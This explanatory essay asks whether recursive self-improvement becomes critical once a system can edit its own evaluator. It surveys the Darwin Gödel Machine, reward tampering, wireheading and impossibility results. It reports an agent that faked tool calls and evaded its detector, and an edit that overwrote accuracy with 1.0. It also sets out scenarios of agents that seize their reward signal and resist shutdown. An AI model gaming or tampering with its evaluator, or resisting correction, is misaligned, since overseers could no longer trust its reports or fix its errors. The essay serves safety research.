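# Can recursive self-improvement include the system's own evaluation function, and is that the critical step?

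## How a self-improvement loop works and where its evaluator sits

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system changes itself, and each change makes it better at producing the next one. The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that rewrites its own code as soon as it has proved the rewrite useful.

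Parts of this are now everyday engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. It describes a system that designs and trains its own successor as still in the future.

Any self-improvement loop needs an evaluator, which is whatever scores a version of the system, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a reward function, a learned judge or a human rater. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines a system as improving itself when it helps to produce a version of itself or its outputs that is better according to some evaluator. Most systems so far do not change the evaluator that people gave them. If a system could rewrite its evaluator, its scores could rise without any gain in ability, and the people in charge would no longer be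 able to rely on those scores to notice.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine, one round at a time

In each round of a self-improvement loop, the system proposes a change to itself, runs the changed version and scores it. A rule called the gate then accepts or rejects the change, and the surviving version starts the next round. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a working example built around a coding agent.

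The agent consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never change, and a harness, the code around the model that makes it an agent. The harness determines the prompts, the tools, and the order in which the agent works through a task. The loop edits only the harness, which is ordinary Python. The first version was deliberately bare, with one tool for running shell commands and one for viewing files and overwriting them whole.

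In each round, the system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed, along with the official tests for that task, and writes a feature request for one general improvement. The parent then implements the request in its own code, which produces a child. The design depends on this being a normal coding job, because an agent that gets better at coding should then also get better at rewriting itself.

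The child then runs on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. It receives the project's code and the report, and its patch counts as correct if the project's tests pass. Full runs are expensive, so testing comes in stages. The child first gets ten tasks to see whether it works at all, then fifty more if it does, and another 140 if it solves over 40% of those and ranks among the archive's top two.

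The gate is looser than one might expect. A child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, whatever else it scored, and about half of the children managed that. The benchmark score does most of its work later, when the loop picks parents. Each agent's chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent at 50% with no children gets a weight of 0.5, and one at 20% with no children gets about 0.05. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight also drops to 0.05. So the score steers the search and vetoes very little, and a weak agent keeps some chance of founding a line that pays off later.

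After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful edits were simple ones that let agents view a file by line range, replace one string instead of rewriting the file, and make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. The last edit put a small evaluator inside the agent but left the outer evaluator unchanged. Anthropic describes SWE-bench as saturated, meaning that models now score close to 100%, so a score of 50% is no longer striking. The 30-point gain still matters because the model's weights were frozen.

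It is harder to say how much of the gain was recursive. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, write every modification, the score reached 39.0%. When they dropped the archive and always built on the latest version, it reached 23.0%. The eleven-point gap between 39% and the full run's 50% is the evidence that better agents were also better improvers. That gap is a loose estimate, because the full run cost about $22,000 and each comparison run about $10,000, and the paper reports repeat runs only for Polyglot.

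The agent could not change the model's weights, the benchmark, or the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues name all three as possible targets for later versions. Some of that has happened. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that in Hyperagents, the procedure that makes the modifications is itself editable.

### What the score stands in for

Zhang and colleagues' true objective was an agent that is good at programming and at improving itself. The loop measured something narrower, the share of at most 200 Python bug reports for which the tests passed. This score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. It rests on the paper's stated assumption that higher benchmark scores indicate better coding and that better coding indicates better self-modification.

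Tests supported the link between benchmark scores and coding ability fairly well. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its run, while the starting agent scored 14.2%. When a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, replaced the original, the evolved harness solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks and the starting harness solved 19.0%. There is less evidence linking coding ability to skill at self-modification, and later designers have tried to measure that skill more directly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants.

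Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true objective once someone optimises the proxy hard. Zhang and colleagues quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a notation for the gap between the scoring rule that designers intend and the one the machine runs. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts to collect a numerical reward, but the notation also applies to a loop that selects agents by score. R(S; θ) is the reward that a scoring rule θ gives to a state of the world S. The intended rule is θ*, and the implemented rule is θₜ, which can change over time. The reward the agent collects, R(S; θₜ), can differ from the reward the designers care about, R(S;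 θ*), in several ways that the literature often conflates.

### Gaming, tampering and open replacement

An agent is gaming its evaluator when it leaves the scoring rule unchanged and finds states that θₜ scores highly but θ* would not. The obvious way for a coding agent to do this is to write the answers to known test cases into its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine made this possible because o1 saw the official tests when it proposed improvements. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign that any agent had done it.

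Tampering is interference with the scoring rule's code, the information that reaches the rule, or the record of its result. The same system provides a real example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a fake tool call and fake test results without running anything. Zhang and colleagues set the loop to fix this, using a score from 0 to 2. Their detector relied on special markers that the agent's code wrote into the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

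One agent scored 1.67 legitimately. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had stopped writing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector found none and the fake calls continued. The agent never changed the detector and could not see the detector's code while modifying itself, but it could edit a file that supplied the evaluator's input. This kind of cheating happened more often when Zhang and colleagues left the detector's code visible.

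In the notation above, this agent left θₜ unchanged and corrupted what the rule could learn about S. Everitt and colleagues call that input tampering and distinguish it from tampering with the reward function itself. A self-improvement loop has further weak points because scores also decide which variants survive. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) lists five operations where an edit can do damage: running a variant, evaluating it, selecting among variants, recording results, and passing material on to later rounds. Its opening example is a two-line edit, surrounded by harmless ones, that overwrites the agent's accuracy with 1.0 just before the program saves it. The older term wireheading, which means obtaining high reward by controlling the signal instead of doing the task, applies to much of this tampering.

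The evaluator can also be replaced openly. Suppose the coding agent could propose replacing SWE-bench with a benchmark in several languages because Python alone had become too easy. This open replacement would deceive nobody, and it might even move θₜ closer to θ*. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no such step, but the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a 2026 system, makes it part of the loop. Replacing the benchmark makes scores hard to compare. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that once the criteria change along with the system, a higher score may reflect a change in what the evaluator measures. A rise from 50% on the old benchmark to 60% on the new one does not by itself show whether the agent improved.

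Evaluator editing is any change that a system makes to its own evaluator, with or without permission. Evaluator tampering is editing that raises the score without serving the evaluation's purpose. Researchers differ on how to identify tampering. For Everitt and colleagues, an agent tampers with its reward function when it breaks the conditions under which the designers expected the implemented reward function to match the intended one. Wang and colleagues want an auditor to be able to identify tampering by comparing the code before and after the change, without considering what the model intended.

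Published counts of "reward hacking" therefore need careful reading, since they can combine agents that hard-code an answer with agents that rewrite their own grade. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses the term for both gaming and tampering. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides it differently, into flawed reward signals and loopholes in the training environment, and acknowledges that the boundary between them is fuzzy.

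### A fixed criterion or a moving one

Chen and colleagues draw their main distinction between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement and has no fixed outside anchor. The Darwin Gödel Machine is bounded in this sense. So is a test in which Anthropic has each new model speed up some training code that must still pass the same correctness checks. The company fixes the goal and the metric in advance. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, so models can improve a great deal against a fixed criterion.

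A loop can be recursive and still keep its evaluator fixed. Pu and colleagues show this with three variants of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. In the simplest variant, the agent adds an instruction to its prompt to run tests before submitting. In the next, it changes the rule that selects its training examples, so that it learns from more corrections of this mistake. In the recursive variant, it changes the procedure that revises such rules. The old procedure made a single adjustment based on failure counts, while the new one searches over several candidate rules and is kept for later rounds. People set the acceptance criteria from outside, and the same criteria apply to all three variants.

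The two surveys therefore use the same phrase for different things. Pu and colleagues count the recursive variant as recursive self-improvement in the full sense. Chen and colleagues' definition would still class it as bounded, because the outside test does not change. Their usage makes evaluator change part of what "open-ended" means, so under it the claim that evaluator change is the critical step is partly a matter of definition.

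### Who checks the changes

Self-improvement loops also differ in how much people review. Chen and colleagues distinguish three degrees of closure. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal scores the changes, and people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review.

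The Darwin Gödel Machine fits the middle description best. No person approved a child before it entered the archive, but Zhang and colleagues monitored the runs, kept a traceable lineage of every change, and did not deploy the agents. A-Evolve-Training, a system in Chen and colleagues' survey, was more autonomous. It ran all of a 30-billion-parameter model's post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. It worked through four rounds over several weeks with no human in the loop, though people had set its objective and the space it searched. A team could also do the reverse, approving every change by hand while letting the system propose a new benchmark each month.

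Chen and colleagues worry most about a closed loop that rewrites its own definition of "better", and they found little published work on it. Their corpus covers 2024 to 2026, with 871 papers from a broad search and 379 from a targeted one. They sorted the papers by what each system improves: its behaviour in deployment (393 papers), its policy through training (340), its evaluator (318) or the research process itself (139), plus 60 papers on theory and safety. Nearly all of the work concerns bounded loops whose outcomes a human still audits. The evaluator category includes ordinary work on designing judges and checkers, so fewer than 318 papers describe systems that edit their own evaluators.

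The survey is a sample with known faults. A single annotator classified the papers, about one in seven papers from the targeted search was off-topic, and work inside the leading companies appears only where they chose to publish it. The last gap matters most here because those companies are the most likely to be running the more closed loops.

### Which evaluators deserve trust

Evaluators differ considerably in how much optimisation they can withstand. Chen and colleagues rank them in four levels, from most to least reliable.

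| Evaluator | What stands behind the score | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checkers and type systems | Sound by construction: an invalid proof does not pass | The formal statement may differ from what people wanted |
| Executed tests, compilers, benchmarks | The program actually ran | Wrong code can pass incomplete tests, and systems eventually game any fixed benchmark |
| Learned judges, such as reward models or language models that grade | Agreement with human raters, about 80% in an early measurement | Biases towards answer position, length and the judge's own style; a ceiling at the judge's competence |
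| The model's own confidence or consistency | Nothing outside the model | It rewards confident mistakes |

Evaluators lower in the table cover more kinds of problems. A proof checker works only on a narrow class of problems, whereas a model can generate a confidence score for any answer. A designer who wants a loop to improve essays or research plans therefore has to use an evaluator near the bottom of the table.

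Chen and colleagues observe that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement sit near the top, and they call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. They also suggest that researchers favor code and mathematics because easy checking makes experiments there fast and easy to publish. They are right to be cautious, since some of the pattern may reflect where researchers have looked. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because a loop that accepts false improvements will build on them in the next round.

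The Darwin Gödel Machine worked at the second level in its main runs. The hallucination experiment shows a limit of any such ranking. The detector was a simple executed check, which ranks well above a learned judge in the table, but it failed because the agent controlled the log that the detector read. A proof checker would be no safer if the system being tested could choose which statement to submit.

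## The view that changing the evaluator is the critical step

People who run a self-improvement loop seldom understand every change it makes, so they rely on the evaluator to separate improvements from damage. Some researchers conclude that the evaluator is the most important part to keep out of the system's reach, because if the system can rewrite it, people may lose the ability to recover from mistakes in the loop.

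### The argument in five premises

No single work sets out the whole argument below. Most of its steps come from Chen et al. and Pu et al.

1. The designers' wishes enter a self-improvement loop mainly through the evaluator, because its score decides which changes survive.
2. While the evaluator stays fixed, anyone can run an old version and a new one against the same standard, so an error that slips through in one round can still come to light later.
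3. Once the system edits the evaluator, the altered evaluator scores every later change, including later changes to the evaluator.
4. Later versions therefore inherit any error in the altered evaluator, and nothing inside the loop marks it as an error.
5. Designers normally correct a loop by correcting its evaluator. A system that can rewrite the evaluator can also undo the correction.

It follows that evaluator editing is the point after which people can no longer count on finding and repairing the system's mistakes.

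Suppose a coding agent's evaluator is a suite of 1,000 tests, and the agent makes the seemingly sensible proposal to drop 50 that often time out. Thirty of those 50 also check how programs handle hostile input. Once they are gone, a variant of the agent that writes faster but less secure code scores higher, because it loses no points for the insecurity. An engineer who kept the original suite could run both versions of the agent on it and see the regression the same day, but one who has only the current suite would just see the score improve.

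Pu and colleagues report a similar case, in which a system revised its skills and its evaluator together. The evaluator's verdicts had to match fixed outside evidence, called anchors. When the experimenters removed the anchors, the evaluator's metric for written reports passed almost everything. A separate skill score rose at the same time, so someone watching that score would have seen progress.

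They also describe an experiment on inheritance in Hyperagents, the system that can edit its own modification procedure. Researchers poisoned its benchmark with tasks that used self-signed security certificates, and the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. This supports the fourth premise but weakens the second, because a fixed standard helps people find an error only if it measures what went wrong. The error survived the clean benchmark, presumably because the benchmark did not test for it.

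### Who holds the view, and how firmly

Chen and colleagues come closest to stating this conclusion. They call the closed loop that rewrites its own definition of "better" the "most consequential cell" in their map of the field. This is a claim about stakes, and they attach no probability to it. One reason they give, which concerns control in general, is that anything that influences an agent can also reach the safeguards running inside its software, so under self-modification the guardrails "become part of the modifiable surface".

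The same survey also contains contrary evidence. During its four unsupervised rounds, A-Evolve-Training raised its development metric to record highs, but its results on an external target did not change. The system detected the mismatch and began to treat a high development score as evidence against a candidate. Chen and colleagues call this the first field observation to suggest that a loop can escape its own corrupted signal. The system could do this because the external target had stayed fixed, as the second premise would predict.

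Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a broader and more hedged claim. It describes three possible futures: progress stalls, people keep directing increasingly automated research, or AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic thinks we are heading toward the second. In the third, it writes, today's rare misalignment could compound from model to model, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". It also allows that the models might be aligned and capable enough to solve the problem, or wise enough to halt development. The essay does not single out changes to the evaluator, but it includes a relevant example from April 2026, when Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's ceiling, while two researchers had recovered about 23%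 in a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, so they kept control of evaluation, which this view treats as the critical step.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, calculates that an alignment technique with 99.9% accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500. These figures are 0.999 raised to the powers of 50 and 500, which assumes that no faults are ever repaired. If an outside test instead found and repaired a tenth of the accumulated faults in each generation, accuracy would settle at about 99%, or about 92% if errors were ten times as common. But if the system's edits reduced the repair rate to zero, Clark's decline would return. In this simple model, having a working check matters more than the error rate.

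An older version of the worry concerns an AI's values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term recursive self-improvement, imagined an AI that first improves itself haphazardly and may pick up "value drift" on the way. It then becomes capable of guaranteed self-improvement, "at which point its values freeze (forever)" (quoted in the forum post *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*). On this account, any drift happens early and the freeze makes it permanent. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost all self-improving systems would protect their goals from modification and their measurements from corruption, which is a reason to expect something like this freeze. The same tendency would protect a sound evaluator, so the timing of the drift matters a great deal.

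On wireheading, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Omohundro for the point that an agent might need to control all existing infrastructure to keep its reward secure.

Lermen (2026) cites interviews in which 20 of 25 leading AI researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. Their answers were about automated research as a whole, so they don't specifically support the claim that changing the evaluator is the critical step.

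### From an altered evaluator to catastrophe

Changing the evaluator alone produces a system that is worse than its score suggests, which is a familiar engineering problem. People lose control only if several other conditions also hold.

For the system to keep improving, the altered evaluator must still select for ability. One that passes everything exerts no selection pressure, so the loop stalls or drifts. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares a fully enclosed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker, which ends in noise. The dangerous case therefore requires an evaluator that no longer tracks what people want but still measures competence well, like the test suite that lost its 30 security tests and kept 950 others.

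The harm a system can do also depends on what it has access to. Nobody deployed the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, so a bad one could do little harm. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the merged code, and an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. A Claude judge also decides whether coding sessions count as successes in the company's statistics. If each new model takes over as reviewer and judge, the evaluator changes along with the system, without anyone deciding to hand evaluation over to it.

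The view also assumes that outside checks fail. Even a closed loop has effects outside itself. Software breaks, customers complain, and independent testers run their own tests, and all of these would have to miss the problem or catch it too late. Pu and colleagues point out that a system able to change its improvement procedure may also change the procedures for auditing and rollback, which would remove two of the checks. Anthropic concedes that people may be unable to build and verify the tools they would need to tell whether alignment was improving or decaying. People have the most control over this assumption, since they can keep tests and records on machines the system cannot reach.

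Finally, something has to stop people from intervening once they notice that the evaluator is faulty. If nothing resists, they can replace it quickly. The harm could still be serious, for instance if insecure code had spread through widely used software, but people could repair the damage. An AI might resist because its values had drifted and it was protecting them, as in Yudkowsky's account, or because people threatened its reward, the possibility at issue in the dispute over wireheading.

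### Systems game fixed evaluators too

A sceptic can fairly argue that if every evaluator fails under enough optimisation pressure, the ability to edit one may only make it fail sooner. Agents exploit even tests they cannot change, and Chen and colleagues themselves write that systems eventually game any fixed benchmark.

The usual reply is that gaming and tampering have different remedies. According to *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), designers can address gaming with a better specification, but preventing tampering requires an architecture in which agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them. If an agent has written known answers into its code, an engineer can add new test cases and rescore every earlier version. New cases don't help if the agent writes its own results file, because it can still record full marks.

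This reply succeeds, but it changes which step counts as critical. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that faked its tool calls made its score worthless without editing the detector. An agent can also edit its evaluator without defeating the remedy, as when it proposes a new benchmark and people keep the old one for comparison. The critical step is therefore the loss of any standard that the system cannot influence, which can happen if the system edits the evaluator or controls what the evaluator sees.

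Keeping the evaluator fixed does not guarantee safety either. Chen and colleagues describe "frame lock-in", in which a loop with an honest and stable evaluator keeps pursuing an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. Detecting this requires criteria from outside the loop. The critical-step argument therefore gives people a reason to keep an independent standard, but it does not justify leaving that standard unexamined.

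### Is a wireheading system useless or dangerous?

It may seem that a system that awards itself full marks would have no further reason to do anything, so it would sit idle until people noticed and switched it off. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* makes a version of this objection in a note, arguing that a reward-maximising agent that hijacks its own reward may never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware.

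The objection fits some real cases, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that was simply less reliable than its perfect score implied. But the note's reason does not apply to self-improvement loops, where the agent's main job is to work on its own code.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent that has to learn its goal from its observations would be dangerous because it wireheads. When people send this idealised agent a high reward, they mean that something in the world is good. But the agent can also conclude that the reward itself is the good thing, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

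The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* illustrates the argument with an agent that receives reward when its camera detects a smiling person. Everything the agent has seen is consistent with reward coming either from smiles or from certain camera images. It can test which is right by gluing a photograph of a smile over the lens. Suppose the agent gives the camera-image explanation a 1% probability, expects a successful trick to add 0.1 units of reward per step, and has a million steps left. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000,000, or 1,000 units, compared with a loss of perhaps a few units if the trick fails. With only 100 steps left, the expected gain is 0.1 units, which is too small to justify risking that loss.

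In this example the trick works, since the reward depends on the camera. The agent then has a long future of maximum reward to protect, and unlike a person on heroin, it stays just as capable. Anyone who might remove the photograph is a threat, and in principle a comet is too. More energy can always make the camera slightly safer, so an agent that maximises total expected reward never has enough. It ends up competing with people for the energy they need to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this type "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

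The argument applies to agents that plan over the long term in a world they are still learning about. It depends on six assumptions, each of which could fail.

| What the argument assumes | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent thinks up explanations for its reward at least as well as a person would | A narrow agent never considers the question |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of experiments rationally | A deliberately pessimistic agent declines the experiment |
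| It has no strong built-in preference for the explanation people intended | An agent that has only ever seen chess positions may not model the computer behind them |
| The experiment is cheap | For an agent with a short horizon, even a brief test costs too much |
| If theory cannot rule out seizing the reward, some course of action probably achieves it | Physical containment may leave no such course of action |
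| A sufficiently advanced agent beats people in a contest for control | People never build an agent that capable, or they keep a decisive advantage |

The first four assumptions imply that the agent will tamper. With the last two, they imply that the tampering will be catastrophic. Someone who accepts only the first four could still expect the agent to be a nuisance that people can switch off.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including short horizons, imitating people and risk aversion, and raise concerns about each. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* shows how the second assumption might fail. Its agent considers several models of the world and judges each action by the worst result that any of them predicts. In one of those models, reward depends on satisfying the human operators, so wireheading earns very little. The agent therefore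 never runs the experiment that would show whether wireheading works.

Two other works help explain why an idle system could still be dangerous. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that wireheading is especially worrying when a person supplies the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent that expects to be able to tamper with its reward later already has reason to avoid being switched off and to hide its intentions. It might pursue its assigned reward until then only to avoid suspicion, so it would look useful while people could still stop it.

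All of this assumes an agent that cares about its future reward, and a self-improvement loop need not produce one. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could tamper with its detector's input without planning to protect the result. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the algorithms of its day were not smart enough to understand their own architecture. Agents that edit their own code have largely overcome that limitation. Long-term planning is harder to judge. Anthropic reports that the length of tasks that models can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months, and that one model could work for at least 16 hours. But a model that can work on one task for a week need not care about its reward a year later, and Cohen and colleagues' argument depends on agents that do.

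## The view that a loop with no outside standard cannot keep improving

A system that takes over its own evaluation might stop improving. On this view, the outside standard drives progress as well as providing safety, so a loop that loses it will stall or decay before runaway improvement can occur. Support comes from computability theory, statistics and experiments with language models. These results establish different things, and some support a weaker claim than people often draw from them.

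### Why no automatic gate is always right

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether an automatic gate can judge every proposed change correctly. They treat each version of an agent as a program with a true score, J, which may be impossible to compute. The gate V compares the current program p with a candidate q, and it must always finish with an answer, 1 for accept or 0 for reject. A sound gate accepts only real improvements, and a complete gate accepts all of them:

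- Sound: if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p).
- Complete: if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1.

A gate can easily be made sound by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything. A gate that requires a formal proof of each improvement is also sound and is more useful than one that rejects everything, but it still rejects infinitely many real improvements.

Theorem 1 states that no gate can have both properties. The proof uses a deliberately simple score, which is 1 if the program halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise.

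1. Suppose that some gate V is both sound and complete.
2. Let the current program p output 0, so that J(p) = 0.
3. Build a candidate q that runs V on the pair (p, q). If V accepts, q outputs 0. If V rejects, q outputs 1.
4. If V accepts q, then J(q) = 0. The gate has accepted a change that is no improvement, so it is not sound.
5. If V rejects q, then J(q) = 1. The gate has rejected a real improvement, so it is not complete.

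The candidate q is good if the gate V rejects it and bad if V accepts it. V has to do one or the other, so no such gate exists. Step 3 requires q to refer to its own code. This is not circular, because a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist.

The same proof works for other scores, such as the success rate on a benchmark or the expected reward in an environment. The score must depend only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, and at least one program must score higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that for the gate alone, the theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can decide nontrivial questions about the behaviour of all other programs. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate by using the gate's own verdict.

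A designer might require only that the loop find one real improvement whenever the proposals include one, without a verdict on every candidate. According to Theorem 2, no automatic search procedure can guarantee even this, even if it can read the code of the program that generates the proposals. The generator in the proof puts one special candidate at the top of its list and fills the rest with copies of p. The special candidate runs the search procedure, then outputs 0 if the procedure picks it and 1 if not. If the procedure picks the special candidate, that candidate is not an improvement, and if the procedure returns a copy of p or nothing, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

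Adding randomness does not restore the guarantee. Suppose a gate flips coins, always finishes, and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time. An ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of flips and accept whenever the gate would accept at least half the time. That program would always be right, which contradicts Theorem 1.

Secrecy is more useful in practice, because a proposer that cannot see the gate's code cannot deliberately build the candidate that defeats it. But that candidate still exists, so the guarantee is still false. The proposer can also learn to predict the gate's decisions by observing which changes pass. Dividing the work among several agents makes no difference, because one program can simulate them all.

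### Bounded tests restore the guarantee

The impossibility proofs require a score that depends on behaviour with no time limit. Practical loops set limits, and Theorem 3 shows that these make a reliable search possible for a more modest, time-bounded score. The designer fixes how long each candidate may run, how many proposals the procedure will consider, and how long the generator may take to produce each one. The procedure tries the proposals in turn and returns the first that beats the current program on the bounded score, so it will find an improvement if any proposal within the limits is one.

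If each of 20 candidates has ten minutes, a full search can take more than three hours. A candidate that ran the whole search inside itself to get the verdict would run out of time and score 0. The limits can grow from round to round, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

Moser and colleagues place today's automated research loops in this bounded regime. But the guarantee covers only the bounded score, and they construct a chain of accepted updates in which that score rises every round while the true score falls.

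These worst-case theorems rule out a gate that is right about every possible candidate, but a gate that errs only on contrived programs could still support a great deal of improvement. The theorems apply equally to automatic gates inside and outside the loop, so they do not show that an outside standard is better. They do not cover gates that consult people, because a person is not a computable procedure that always halts. Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to ground some decisions outside the loop. That is sensible advice, but the exclusion of people from the theorems is not evidence that people judge better. An agent may also learn to predict a human reviewer's preferences.

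### What a loop can learn from its own evidence

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue more directly for outside evidence in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. They study agents that write both a policy and the tests for it. The limit they describe depends on how different good and bad changes look to the agent, and it does not require self-referring programs.

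The evidence about a change is everything the agent can see about it, such as test results and transcripts. This evidence has probability distribution P₊ for good changes and P₋ for bad ones. The total variation distance (TV) between the two is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same observable event under P₊ and P₋. It is 0 if the distributions are identical, and 1 if the evidence always distinguishes good changes from bad ones.

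Let α be the probability that the gate rejects a good change and β the probability that it accepts a bad one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

Whether the gate accepts a change depends on the evidence. It accepts good changes with probability 1 − α and bad ones with probability β, and these probabilities can differ by at most TV. So 1 − α − β ≤ TV, which rearranges to the limit above.

With a distance of 0.1, the two error rates add up to at least 0.9. A gate that rejects only 10% of good changes therefore accepts at least 80% of bad ones. A gate with equal error rates gets at least 45% of each kind wrong, which is barely better than tossing a coin. With a distance of 0.9, the error rates could add up to as little as 0.1.

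When an agent makes the same mistake in its work and in its tests, the tests probably do little to distinguish faulty work from correct work. For example, an agent might write a program to read dates and wrongly assume that the month always comes first. If its tests contain only American dates, both the faulty program and a correct one would pass, no matter how many times the agent runs them.

Guo and colleagues note that some self-written tests do distinguish good changes from bad, so this result does not show that evidence from inside a loop is always uninformative. Outside evidence helps only to the extent that it distinguishes good changes from bad better than the inside evidence does, so a second reviewer that also checked only American dates would add nothing.

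Repeated voting has a similar limitation. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) proves that a majority vote over independent runs makes a randomised checker more reliable without changing which answers it accepts. If a judge usually accepts a particular wrong answer, extra votes make it more likely to accept that answer. The proof also requires the runs to be independent, and several calls to the same language model may not be.

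### Models that revise their own answers

In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) asked three small language models to improve their own answers ten times in a row. The 144 sequences covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In half of them, the model worked alone throughout. In the others, it received only one outside check, such as a single calculation, in the third round.

Without the check, the models changed their answers less and less. DeVilling measured how much of the text changed between successive answers, using normalised edit distance. The distance fell by 55%, from 0.193 in rounds one and two to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. The drop ranged from 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 84% for Claude 3 Haiku. A model that had found the right answer would also stop changing it, so smaller edits alone don't show that improvement stalled. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level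 or fell slightly.

In the sequences with a check, the amount of change rose by 28%, from 0.148 in round two to 0.190 in round four. Text can change without becoming more accurate, so this increase is weaker support for outside checks than it may appear. The models tested were also small ones from 2024, and DeVilling leaves open whether larger models would show the same pattern. The tested models revised answers rather than their own code or weights, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about self-improvement loops.

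Other experiments support the same conclusion, with exceptions. According to Chen and colleagues, an influential study by Huang and colleagues found that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. Later work found that self-correction still has some value when a model revisits explicit, checkable requirements. For example, a model can count the words in its own summary, although it cannot settle a doubtful historical claim by rereading it.

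Chen and colleagues also report a study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs. Revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness to the original less. Most new systems in their survey therefore use an outside signal, for instance by running the code or looking up a source.

### Training on a model's own output

An older worry about closed loops concerned training data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that indiscriminate training on model-generated content causes irreversible defects in the resulting models, a decline now known as model collapse. Rare kinds of data tend to disappear first.

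Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, gives a simple account of why imitation alone cannot improve a model. Suppose a successor R learns to match the output of a model Q. Its expected training loss is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

where H(Q) is fixed and D(Q‖R) measures how far R departs from Q. The loss is lowest when R is identical to Q. Perfect training therefore produces the same model again, and any improvement has to come from some further objective.

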